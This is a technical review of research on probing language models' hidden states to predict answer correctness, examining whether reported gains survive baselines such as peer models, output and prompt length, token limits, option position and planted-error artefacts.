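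The test also penalises the external probe. An external probe that tracked only its own model's correctness would be right about 80% of the time on all questions. On the disagreement subset, it would always be wrong, with an AUROC of 0, because the target is wrong whenever the probe's own model is right. The subset therefore makes this signal misleading instead of just removing it. Some of the gap for a given target could come from private information in the source model that misleads the external probe, even if the target's states contain no such information. Using the best of several external probes limits this problem, and the penalty appears small given external scores of about 0.48 to 0.56, but the gap is small too.

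This weakens the conclusion about each individual target more than the general conclusion, because the handicap exists only if some model's hidden states carry private information about its own correctness. A conditional comparison on all questions would avoid the handicap if the baseline included both the outside model's hidden states and whether that model answered correctly.

The results also include scores for the embedding model on the disagreement subset, but that model gives no answers, so it can't disagree with the target. The paper doesn't explain which questions these scores cover.

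### Mathematics and the larger model

The evidence that there is no advantage in mathematics comes mostly from MATH. Its disagreement subsets contain 2,519 to 2,967 questions, more than those of any factual dataset, so a gap of 0.02 had a reasonable chance of being detected. GSM1K has only 142 to 216 such questions per pair of models. With 142 questions, the uncertainty in a single AUROC is about ±0.1, so GSM1K provides almost no evidence about an effect of this size.

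The difference may also be due more to answer length than to mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues limit factual answers to 32 tokens and mathematical solutions to 2,048. A model may already have retrieved its answer when it finishes reading a factual question, but when it finishes reading a MATH problem, it hasn't yet made the mistakes that will decide whether it succeeds. Ashuach and colleagues suggest instead that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty for every model. Testing long factual answers and one-step sums would help separate the two explanations.

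Ashuach and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen-3-32B as an additional target and an additional source. As a target, the larger model has significant leads of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, and none on Mintaka. The paper states that both leads are also significant for the best layers, but its table marks only HotpotQA as significant and lists a non-significant 0.012 for TriviaQA. The leads of Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B on Mintaka are no longer significant in this analysis. Their size doesn't change, so the likely reason is a stricter correction for the larger number of comparisons.

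Adding the 32-billion-parameter model as a source left 27 of the 30 gaps for the original three targets unchanged to three decimal places, although it should have made the external baseline harder to beat. Only gaps on GSM1K's disagreement subsets changed. If the paper included the larger model everywhere, that model's states were almost never the best outside predictor. That would mean the factual gaps persist even against a much larger outside model, but the result is surprising enough that it is worth checking for a reporting error.

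To test what the self-probes respond to, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed them after "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the target's states for the resulting sentence. These probes recovered 54% of the original probe's advantage over chance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, but scored at chance on GSM1K. Much of the factual signal therefore seems to be familiarity with what the question mentions. This could be general fame, which other models also represent, or the target's own memory of the subject. Running the stripped questions through the outside models as well, and scoring all the probes on the disagreement subsets, would help distinguish the two.

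### Generalized correctness models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, conclude the opposite, that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They fine-tune a language model, rather than training a probe, to predict whether it or another model answers correctly. In their main test, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives AUROCs.

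| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicts Llama's correctness better than Llama does, especially when it is given Llama's response. Xiao and colleagues explain that Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly, so it can check the response against its own knowledge. The same pattern appears without fine-tuning in a grid of five smaller models, where Qwen3-8B predicts the correctness of each of the other four better than that model predicts its own.

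Comparing a weak model's self-prediction with a strong model's outside prediction mixes self-knowledge with general ability. To cancel out ability, we can average the two models' self-predictions and subtract the average of their outside predictions, since each model is then the predictor once in each average. Given only the question, the 70-billion-scale models have a self-advantage of about 0.013. Two pairs of smaller models have advantages of 0.005 (Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B) and 0.009 (Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3.1-8B). With about 3,500 test questions, each of these advantages could be noise, but all are positive, so the data don't rule out a small advantage like the one Ashuach and colleagues report.

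When the predictor also reads the response, the difference for the two large models reverses to −0.017. A possible explanation is that a model accepts its own mistaken answer when checking it, while a different model may detect the error.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models to produce what they call a generalized correctness model. It predicts Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. This shows that other models' successes and failures are useful training data. Both predictors are versions of Qwen3-8B and could use whatever the model represents about itself, so the result isn't evidence against self-knowledge. The general model also trained on about eight times as many examples.

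Removing the target's name from the general model's input gives a better indication of how much the models share. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, this lowers the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor gains little from information about which model answered. But none of these tests isolates the questions on which models disagree, so they can't show whether agreement hides a small amount of self-knowledge.

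### Whether an outside model is an input-only baseline

An outside model's hidden states depend only on the text, so a classifier trained on them is an input-only baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) similarly includes a frozen encoder (a separate network whose weights stay fixed) among the baselines that a correctness probe should have to beat. The other baselines are the answer's text, the task's difficulty and the probability margin in the model's own output.

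However, a tie with an outside model doesn't show that the labels follow from surface cues. Gemma's states may predict Llama's correctness as well as Llama's own states do because both models learned the same facts and fail on the same questions. The small encoder that Seo and colleagues used largely avoids this confound, though it can miss public information such as fame. A peer model captures more of that information but also encodes private information that correlates with the target's. Peer models are therefore the right baseline for testing whether a model has special access to its own correctness, but a poor one for detecting dataset flaws.

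Even if a probe beats every outside model, that doesn't show that it detects correctness rather than the model's judgement of its own answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether a response is correct from whether the model judges it to be correct. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, conventional correctness directions often rank wrong responses that the model judges correct above right ones that it judges wrong. An outside model may lack information about this self-judgement, so the self-judgement could produce a premium gap on factual questions. The probe would then fail on the errors that the model is confident about.

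## Length as a predictor of correctness in code and reasoning

A token count takes the least compute of any baseline, far less than a second language model, and it can be surprisingly hard to outperform. Prompt length is fixed before the model starts writing, so it can only provide information about the task, while output length can also provide information about how the attempt went.

### Prompt length and code that passes its tests

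*Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether prompt length could explain the success of its probe on Qwen3-4B. The probe predicts from the last prompt token whether the model's first attempt at a coding task will pass. Harder LiveCodeBench tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe might only be tracking length.

In the current version of the paper, the probe has an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a logistic regression on prompt length alone. When Di Cicco removes the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states, the probe still reaches 0.842.

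This removal is called residualization, and it treats each dimension of the hidden state separately. Let hᵢⱼ be the value of dimension j for task i, and let Lᵢ be the number of tokens in the task's prompt. A regression on the training tasks fits a straight line:

hᵢⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼ·Lᵢ

The residual is the part that the line doesn't predict:

rᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ·Lᵢ)

Di Cicco does this for every dimension and trains the probe on the residuals. Di Cicco fits the lines without the test tasks, then uses the same lines to compute the test tasks' residuals. If the test tasks were included in the fit, the features of each one would depend on the rest of the test set, and the score would no longer measure how well the method works on new tasks. Di Cicco therefore refits all the lines for each random split.

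Residualization removes only linear effects. Suppose five prompts have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and one dimension has the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so residualization subtracts the average of 2 from each value. The residuals are still highest for the shortest and longest prompts, and a probe could use this if the model fails more often on those prompts.

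This probably isn't a serious problem. Di Cicco also trained three nonlinear models on prompt length, and none did better than the logistic regression. If no function of length gets much above 0.66, leftover length information alone can't explain the probe's 0.842.

Other signs of difficulty, such as a task's topic, are more worrying. The topic may show how hard a task is, and residualization removes only the part of this information that varies linearly with length. The tasks are divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, so an obvious next test is a baseline that predicts correctness from the tier.

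Di Cicco also says the residualized probe must beat the length baseline to show a signal beyond length. This requirement is too strict. If length scored 0.66 and a residualized probe scored 0.60, the probe would still show a signal that length doesn't linearly explain. The difference between 0.842 and 0.657 also isn't the conditional gain over length.

### What changed between versions

The scores differ considerably between versions of the paper:

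| Version | Probe | Probe after residualization | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early abstract | 0.931 | not given | 0.754 |
| Earlier text, 768-token limit | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.720 |
| Current version, 1,024-token limit | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.657 |

The model may write only a limited number of tokens per attempt, and a program cut off at that limit fails its tests. In the earlier text, at least 136 of the failed first attempts had reached the limit. Di Cicco attributes this to repetitive, broken code and excludes these attempts from a separate analysis of repairs, but keeps them in the probe's data because the problem supposedly affects only the repairs.

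The length limit could also affect the probe. If some programs fail because they are cut off, a probe can predict those failures by estimating how long a program the task needs. The first-attempt pass rate was 15.8% in an earlier version of the text and is 40.1% in the current one, so many of the old failures may have been programs that were cut off. Both the probe and the length baseline also score lower now, as we would expect if they had partly been predicting truncation. But Di Cicco may have changed other parts of the setup, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the limit.

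The repair analysis has changed even more. It looks for a direction v in the hidden states that separates successful repairs from failed ones, then residualizes against failed-code length, prompt growth and error type. One text, with 246 repairs, reports that v remains statistically significant. Another, with 236, reports that the norm of v falls from 9.76 to 3.72 and that v is no longer significant (p = 0.126).

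Di Cicco residualizes only against features whose averages differ between successful and failed repairs, and warns that removing a balanced feature would artificially collapse the signal. This warning is incorrect for a single feature. Residualization changes v to v − b·d, where b contains the regression slopes and d is the difference in the feature's average between the two groups. A balanced feature has d = 0, so removing it leaves v unchanged.

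### Whether the probe reads the problem or the program

A probe at the last prompt token can't respond to the quality of the code, because the model hasn't written any code yet. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much this matters. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each problem and trained probes at three points: after the model had read the problem, after it had written the program, and when it was later asked whether the program was correct.

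The table gives the AUROC over all programs ("pooled") and over pairs of a passing and a failing program for the same problem ("within").

| Where the probe reads | Qwen, pooled | Qwen, within | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When asked to judge | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

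For Qwen, a probe given only the problem does as well as one given the program. Like any question-only baseline, the problem-only probe should score exactly 0.5 within a single problem, so the small deviations from 0.5 are probably numerical noise. Di Cicco's 0.881 comes from the same position in a related model, so it probably also reflects mostly which problems the model can solve.

The program matters more for gpt-oss, where the within-problem score reaches 0.781. But failing programs may be longer than passing ones even on the same problem. None of the six predictors that Campos and colleagues compare uses length, so we don't know how close a token count alone would come to 0.781.

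They also tested the judging-pass probes on programming languages and benchmarks missing from the training data. When the language changed between Python, C++ and Java, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. The AUROC of the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct hardly changed, at about 0.76 for Qwen and 0.69 for gpt-oss. The probe therefore lost most of its lead over this simple measure for Qwen and all of it for gpt-oss.

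The language test is a weak check for length or difficulty cues because the three versions of the benchmark contain the same problems. No problem appears in both the training and test data, but a rule like "long descriptions mean hard problems" would work equally well in all three languages.

Transfer between benchmarks is a harder test. BigCodeBench has practical programming tasks that call libraries, while LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles. On BigCodeBench, a Qwen probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656, not far below the 0.688 of one trained on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, the probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.697, compared with 0.844 for the one trained on LiveCodeBench. Asking the model whether a program was correct and using the probability of "Yes" scored 0.815 on LiveCodeBench without any training on labelled programs.

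Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. These scored slightly below chance when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench (0.48 for both models). For Qwen, restricting the probe to six directions that control the verdict raised its score on new languages from 0.668 to 0.728. They found these directions by copying parts of one hidden state into another. Random sets of six directions did no better than the ordinary probe, so having fewer dimensions doesn't explain the gain. The method had no significant advantage on gpt-oss.

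### Why wrong answers run long

Output length often predicts correctness much better than prompt length does. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tests eight model configurations on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Output length alone predicts correctness with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, which is higher than many correctness probes achieve.

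Length can also account for cues that seem more meaningful, such as words of doubt that appear to signal the model's uncertainty. Counting these words predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but long answers contain more words of every kind. After Althoubi residualizes the count on length, its AUROC falls to 0.474.

Wrong answers can be long because hard problems need more steps and also cause more mistakes. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's responses get longer as MATH-500 problems get harder, and that its wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones on three maths datasets. *LSPO* (2025) treats length as a sign of how difficult a problem is for the model and as a predictor of accuracy.

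Mistakes can also make an answer longer. *Re²* (2026) samples 128 responses to each problem, which keeps difficulty fixed. In the cases it examines, the longer responses usually contain an early mistake, such as a wrong approach, and the model rarely recovers no matter how much more it writes.

Many length comparisons don't distinguish these two explanations. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, finds that the ten best models write much longer responses when they fail, and suggests that they write more when they are struggling. But it groups responses by the share of attempts at each question that succeeded, so the questions a model always fails are also likely to be the hardest. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that errors on questions about what other people believe cluster among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks.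 Complexity may cause both the length and the errors, or it may trigger long, unproductive reasoning, which the paper gives as the cause of the errors.

The experimental setup can also create a relationship between length and correctness. A token limit can cut off long answers, which are then marked wrong, and a grader may misread a correct answer in a long response. Althoubi reduces both risks by allowing 32,768 tokens and comparing each final answer directly with the answer key. The high scores on MATH-500 are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the grading, although they still partly reflect differences in problem difficulty.

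The predictive value of length also depends on the type of question. Althoubi cites earlier work that found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and attributed the signal to reasoning training. But on open-ended maths, Althoubi finds that length is equally predictive whether the same model's reasoning mode is on or off, and concludes that the answer format matters more. A length baseline from a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore be far too weak for open-ended problems.

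### When the token limit decides the label

Kirin tests whether hidden states add anything to length and token confidence as predictors of correctness in Ouro-RLTT. Ouro-RLTT is a looped language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, and the probe reads hidden states from all four passes. The first test uses 170 maths word problems from GSM8K, with four answers to each.

| Features | AUROC |
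|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.569 |
| Length | 0.687 |
| Length and token confidence | 0.731 |
| Hidden states | 0.745 |
| All of them | 0.797 |

Hidden states alone give an AUROC only 0.014 higher than the surface features, but adding them to those features raises the AUROC by 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112). This appears to be good evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness that length and confidence lack.

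Kirin later found that many of the labels were wrong. The original test limited each answer to 224 new tokens. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers from which a final number could be extracted were correct. The original procedure marked 747 of the 2,400 answers as wrong when they were right, about four-fifths of all the answers it marked as wrong.

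If the original labels had errors at a similar rate, the probe was mostly predicting whether the model would finish within 224 tokens. The gain of 0.066 may be real, but it is a gain in predicting that label. Length naturally predicts whether the model finishes within the limit, so the strong length baseline doesn't show that long answers contain more mathematical mistakes.

The way Kirin cut the text caused another leak. To hide the correct number from the probe, Kirin cut each answer at the final-answer line or the first appearance of that number, whichever came first. Wrong answers often don't contain the correct number, so this rule would tend to make right answers shorter. Part of the length cue may come from the cut.

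Unfinished answers can also make a probe look useful for choosing between answers. Kirin gave the model synthetic logic puzzles called Horizon Logic and had the probe choose among four answers to each. On 39 puzzles with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. But a selector that used only length and formatting features, including whether the answer had reached the token limit, chose correctly 35 times. In 26 of the puzzles, avoiding answers with no readable conclusion guaranteed a correct choice.

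Kirin then resampled until every puzzle had four readable answers. On 32 mixed puzzles, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface selector 24, compared with about 21 for random choice. The probe's lead over the surface selector is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which question features belong in the baseline

When predicting correctness on Horizon Logic, Kirin excludes answers with no readable conclusion, which keeps most unfinished answers out of the labels. The baseline uses text length, token confidence and whether the answer reached the limit. A later check adds prompt length and proof depth (the number of rules the solver has to apply) as measures of difficulty. The table gives the gain from hidden states, with 95% intervals.

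| Questions | Original baseline | With prompt length and proof depth |
|---|---|---|
| 680 questions | +0.111 (0.056 to 0.169) | +0.106 (0.054 to 0.165) |
| 599 fresh questions | +0.095 (0.012 to 0.177) | +0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) |

Controlling for difficulty hardly affects the first result but removes two-thirds of the second. The two controlled gains differ by 0.074, with a standard error of about 0.04, and their intervals overlap considerably, so the difference could easily be chance. The same program also generated both sets, so these results don't justify concluding that the signal is real in one and absent in the other.

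The first set alone would have suggested that the baseline didn't need prompt length and proof depth, but the second shows that this conclusion was unsafe. It is therefore better to choose baseline features before seeing the results, based on what plausibly makes the task hard, than to drop features because they made no difference in one sample. The reversal also shows that a gain over a baseline that omits an obvious measure of difficulty is weak evidence, even when the gain appears repeatedly.

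Kirin followed this approach on another 1,164 puzzles, all with a proof depth of 3 or 4, and fixed six question features in advance. These features include the correct option, because the hidden states turned out to encode it. The probe reads only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that have not stated a conclusion by then. Every answer is therefore the same length when the probe reads it, so output length can't directly reveal the label.

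The hidden states add 0.153 over token confidence alone. They add 0.053 when the baseline includes the six question features, with an interval of −0.006 to 0.109. Whether this interval excludes zero depends on how ties are broken when assigning questions to cross-validation folds. Kirin tried 31 random orders, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

Kirin's within-question test is more convincing. The probe scores the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. Kirin identifies a likely cue in how early the conclusion appears. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the conclusion appears earlier in the wrong answer 78% of the time. The probe ranks 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest.

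On these puzzles, wrong answers tend to reach a conclusion sooner than right ones, which Kirin suggests may reflect a model concluding too early. A rule learned from maths problems that long answers are usually wrong could therefore be backwards here. All the answers are the same length at 48 tokens, but the probe may still be detecting signs of how soon the model will finish.

The within-question result doesn't clearly extend to GSM8K. With corrected labels and a cut after 96 tokens, the probe ranks the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is compatible with chance.

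### Backtracking in arithmetic search

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, study backtracking in a model with only 3 million parameters, which they trained to combine six numbers into a target number. The model writes out each calculation, and it writes "BACK" each time it abandons an approach and returns to an earlier state. Their probes predict whether the final expression will be correct, with an AUROC that is above chance early on and rises to about 0.94 by the end.

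Traces with many BACK steps are longer, so they contribute more positions to the data. To check whether these traces cause the rise, Nwadike and colleagues repeat the analysis using only traces with at most eight BACK steps and find nearly the same curve, which shows that a few very long searches aren't responsible. But a trace with no BACK steps can be much shorter than one with eight, so the probe could still be using length. A baseline that counts the BACK steps so far would test this directly.

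By the end, the model has written most or all of its solution, so the probe's high score there may also come from checking a visible answer rather than forecasting one. Kirin found the same problem on Horizon Logic, where 56% of the readable answers to 510 puzzles stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line.

Nwadike and colleagues use a second label, reachability, which records whether the target can still be reached from the current numbers without going back. This label can change several times within a trace, so the trace's total length can't fully predict it. But they note that BACK steps tend to restore a state from which the target is reachable, so a probe could often predict the label just by recognising that the model has gone back.

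## Answer position, formatting and planted errors

A candidate answer's position among the alternatives, its formatting, or the way someone planted an error in it can also reveal its label. These cues can remain even when right and wrong answers are equally long.

### The position of an option

Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, and the right one comes first 40% of the time and in each other place 20% of the time. A classifier that knows only an option's position would give first options a score of 0.4 and all others 0.2. The first option is wrong in 60% of questions and each question has three wrong options, so 20% of all wrong options come first. Pairing a random right option with a random wrong one gives four cases:

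| Right option | Wrong option | Share of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Not first | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | Right option |
| First | First | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | Tie |
| Not first | Not first | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Tie |
| Not first | First | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Wrong option |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.32 + ½(0.08 + 0.48) = 0.60.

Balancing the positions removes the cue. If the right option comes first in 25% of questions, then 25% of the wrong options (75% divided by three) also come first, and the same holds for every other position. A classifier that scores options by position alone then has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever score it gives each position.

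If the right option comes first with probability p above 25%, and otherwise falls equally often in the other three positions, the position-only AUROC is 0.5 + (4p − 1)/6. Reaching 0.90 would require p = 0.85. An ordinary imbalance can therefore explain a score modestly above chance, but not a very high one.

Comparing options within the same question removes the effect of difficulty but not the position cue. In the example, a right option in first place scores above all three wrong ones. A right option elsewhere scores below the first option and ties with the other two, so it gets a third of the credit if ties count as half. The within-question score is 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓, again 0.60.

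The experimenter also has to balance the label that the probe predicts. If the label is the option the model chooses, and the model chooses the first option more often than the others, position will predict the label even when the answer key is balanced.

### Probing each option on ARC-Easy

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained a probe of this kind on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 four-option school science questions from ARC-Easy. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether an option is correct from the hidden state at the line break after it. They tested on a tenth of the questions and kept all four options of each question on the same side of the train-test split.

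The probe's AUROC is low in early layers, rises through the middle ones and stays high through the last layer. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give the exact values. How often the probe gives its highest score to the correct option follows the same pattern.

Wong and colleagues' only baseline is random chance. They don't report how often the correct option appears in each position, and they didn't balance or permute the positions for this probe. They acknowledge that they didn't evaluate position or length biases. The paper describes the label both as the true answer and as the option the model will select, so it isn't clear which would need balancing.

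They did shuffle the option letters for a second probe, which predicts the winning option after the model has read all four. Just after the last option, this probe could identify the winner's place in the list but not its new letter. Near the point where the model answers, it could identify the letter but not the place. The shuffle separates an option's place from its letter, but it leaves the options in the same order, so a rule like "the first option is usually right" would work as well after the shuffle as before.

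The hidden states contain information about position. When Wong and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation at the option letters, the first direction separated the first option from the rest, which is the feature the classifier in the example needs.

Another of their experiments suggests that the per-option probe uses more than position. They moved the correct option's text to a different letter in a prompt and ran the model on both versions. Then, in the altered prompt, they changed the hidden state after each affected option, only along the probe's direction, to match the state at the same letter in the original. This restored about 75% of the original answer's lost score in Llama and 38% in Qwen. If the direction encoded only position, its value at a given letter would have been the same in both prompts, and the change would have had no effect.

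The direction could still encode some other property of the option's text. Wong and colleagues also tested the ARC-Easy probe on an artificial task where the question states a colour and then asks for it. The AUROC reached 1.0 across the middle and later layers of both models. But only the correct option repeats a word from the question, so a probe that measured word overlap would also score 1.0. An overlap baseline on ARC-Easy would show whether the probe could have learned this cue there.

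### Planted errors

Experimenters can plant errors themselves instead of relying on naturally wrong answers, but a probe may then detect the editing. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, study this type of data with 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, generated from twelve templates. For the corrupted versions, a program replaces the answer to one step with a wrong one and recomputes any later steps from it.

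A logistic regression on the hidden states distinguishes corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997 in five model set-ups, four standard and one with extended reasoning. Goel and colleagues also trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The table shows the range across the five set-ups.

| Planted error | Change to the correct step | AUROC when left out of training |
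|---|---|---|
| Off by one | Adds 1 | 0.916–0.992 |
| Wrong operator | For example, adds instead of multiplying | 0.930–1.00 |
| Wrong unit | For example, hours for minutes | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | Multiplies by 10 | 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage base | Uses 100 − p for p | 0.987–1.00 |

They conclude that the probe detects an abstract state of corruption rather than the marks of particular errors. They repeated the main test with every version of a problem in the same fold, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003, which rules out the possibility that the probe was recognizing individual problems. But each template has about 42 problems, so the test problems still share their wording with the training problems.

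The comparison with "surface signals" doesn't test for text cues either, because its six signals measure the model's uncertainty about the words it writes next, not properties of the text. The best signal reaches 0.574 to 0.694, depending on the set-up. Goel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label by construction, but they report no classifier trained on those features.

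The nearest thing to such a classifier is in their appendix, where they trained probes on layer 0 as well. At this layer the model hasn't done any computation yet, and each token is represented by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Averaging these vectors over the prompt gives roughly the same information as counting how often each word appears. A probe on this average alone reaches an AUROC of about 0.91.

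Goel and colleagues attribute the 0.91 to averaging over tokens that include those after the error, when the network has already processed it. That can't be right, because the network hasn't processed anything at layer 0. They also conclude that the signal comes from computation, not token identity, because a layer-0 probe on the last token alone scores exactly 0.500. But if every prompt ends in the same token, that token's vector is the same for clean and corrupted prompts, so the probe has to score 0.5.

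Much of the detection could therefore come from the edited text. The rise from 0.91 to 0.99 shows that later layers make the distinction easier, but this could be because they check the arithmetic or just because they represent the numbers better.

Transfer to new error types is also weaker evidence than it seems. Multiplying by 10 makes a number larger, and confusing hours with minutes can too, so a probe trained on one error could detect the other by flagging unusually large numbers. Off-by-one errors are the best evidence for real error detection, as Goel and colleagues argue, because they barely change the size of the number. But if the templates use mostly round prices and percentages, the correct results will often be round too, and adding 1 makes them look unusual.

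The paper states that clean examples were "pooled across splits" in this test. If the same clean examples appeared in training and testing, the scores are too high, because the probe could have memorised them. The test may also be small. Each standard model has 258 outputs, and the reported accuracies match fractions of 86 (29.1% is 25 out of 86). This suggests 86 problems, each tested in three conditions, or about 17 problems per error type.

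Two changes to the data would help distinguish a probe that detects errors from one that detects editing. The experimenter could edit some steps without making them wrong, for example by replacing a correct result with an equivalent expression. The experimenter could also take the wrong values from the correct answers to other problems from the same template, so that each number appears equally often as a right and a wrong answer. A probe would then have to relate the number to its problem.

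Even a perfect detector of planted errors may not predict whether the model will answer correctly. Goel and colleagues tested whether their probe could tell which planted errors turned a right final answer into a wrong one, and its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean versions, so at most about 27 of the 86 problems could have gone from right to wrong. With so few cases, each AUROC is uncertain by at least 0.13 in either direction, and the probe may still have a modest ability to predict failures.

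### Formatting and the base rate

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute one of their results to formatting, though their experimental design makes this explanation doubtful. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Tahimic and Cheng searched the features of Gemma-2-2B for one that is more active before the model writes a correct program and another that is more active before an incorrect one. The programs attempt short Python problems and count as correct if they pass three tests.

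Both features have an AUROC of only about 0.6, but their F1 scores look very different. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, with recall, the share of the target class that gets flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature for incorrect programs scores 0.821, and the feature for correct programs scores 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but have no corresponding representation of correct code.

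The difference comes almost entirely from the base rate. Only 29.9% of the programs are correct. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the target class's share q, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). This gives 0.824 for always predicting "incorrect" and 0.460 for always predicting "correct". The reported percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, from which we can recover the counts:

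| | Correct programs (116) | Incorrect programs (272) | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as incorrect | 113 | 268 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Flagged as correct | 96 | 169 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The feature for incorrect programs flags 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 that work. It would be useless as the alarm that Tahimic and Cheng propose, because a developer would have to review nearly every program. Only the feature for correct programs beats its trivial baseline, and the margin is small.

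The base rate probably also explains why error detection seemed to improve when the model's output became more random. The F1 for incorrect programs rose from 0.821 to 0.986 at the highest sampling temperature. Tahimic and Cheng take this as a sign of robustness, but more random code fails more often, and flagging every program would also score about 0.986 if 97% of them failed.

An AUROC of 0.6 on 388 programs is about three standard errors above chance, so the features contain a little information. Formatting is an unlikely source of it, because Tahimic and Cheng read the features at the last token of the prompt, before any code exists, and every prompt follows the same template. They write that the feature for correct programs gives false positives on well-formatted wrong code, but their evidence is that the feature makes formatting tokens more likely in the output. This concerns what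 the model may write next, not what activates the feature.

Problem difficulty is a more plausible cue at this position. Prompt length alone was somewhat predictive in Di Cicco's study of another model. Tahimic and Cheng do not report a prompt-length baseline.

### An answer's place in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it, and try again before giving a final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers is correct. They split each reasoning chain at words like "wait" and "alternatively", merged the pieces so that every chunk contained one answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade that answer. Each probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk.

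With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC is 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, a set of competition problems. It is 0.67 on logic puzzles, although the text says that every probe exceeds 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues did not control for a chunk's place in the chain. Their position test varies how far into a chunk the probe reads, and shows that the probe's accuracy rises as it gets closer to the answer. It doesn't test whether the third answer in a chain is more likely to be right than the first.

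Accuracy could both rise and fall with an answer's position in the chain. Suppose a model answers an easy problem right twice, a medium one wrong once and then right twice, and a hard one wrong six times. The share of right answers is one-third in first position, two-thirds in second, a half in third and zero after that. A baseline that fits a straight line to the chunk number would miss much of this pattern. Comparing answers from the same chain wouldn't remove the position cue either, because in the medium problem the later answers are the right ones.

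The closest comparison in the paper is a rule that stops every chain after a fixed number of chunks. With similar compute, stopping when the probe's confidence is high gives 87.4% accuracy on MATH, compared with about 82.5% for the fixed rule. The probe is therefore more useful than a chunk count alone. But the fixed rule treats all problems alike, so a probe that combined the chunk number with the problem's difficulty could also beat the fixed rule without evaluating any answer.

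How well position predicts correctness depends on how the experimenter obtains the answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupts a model after each reasoning step and asks for an immediate answer. Accuracy is 1.5% before the first step and rises gradually with each one. In data like these, the number of completed steps would strongly predict correctness.

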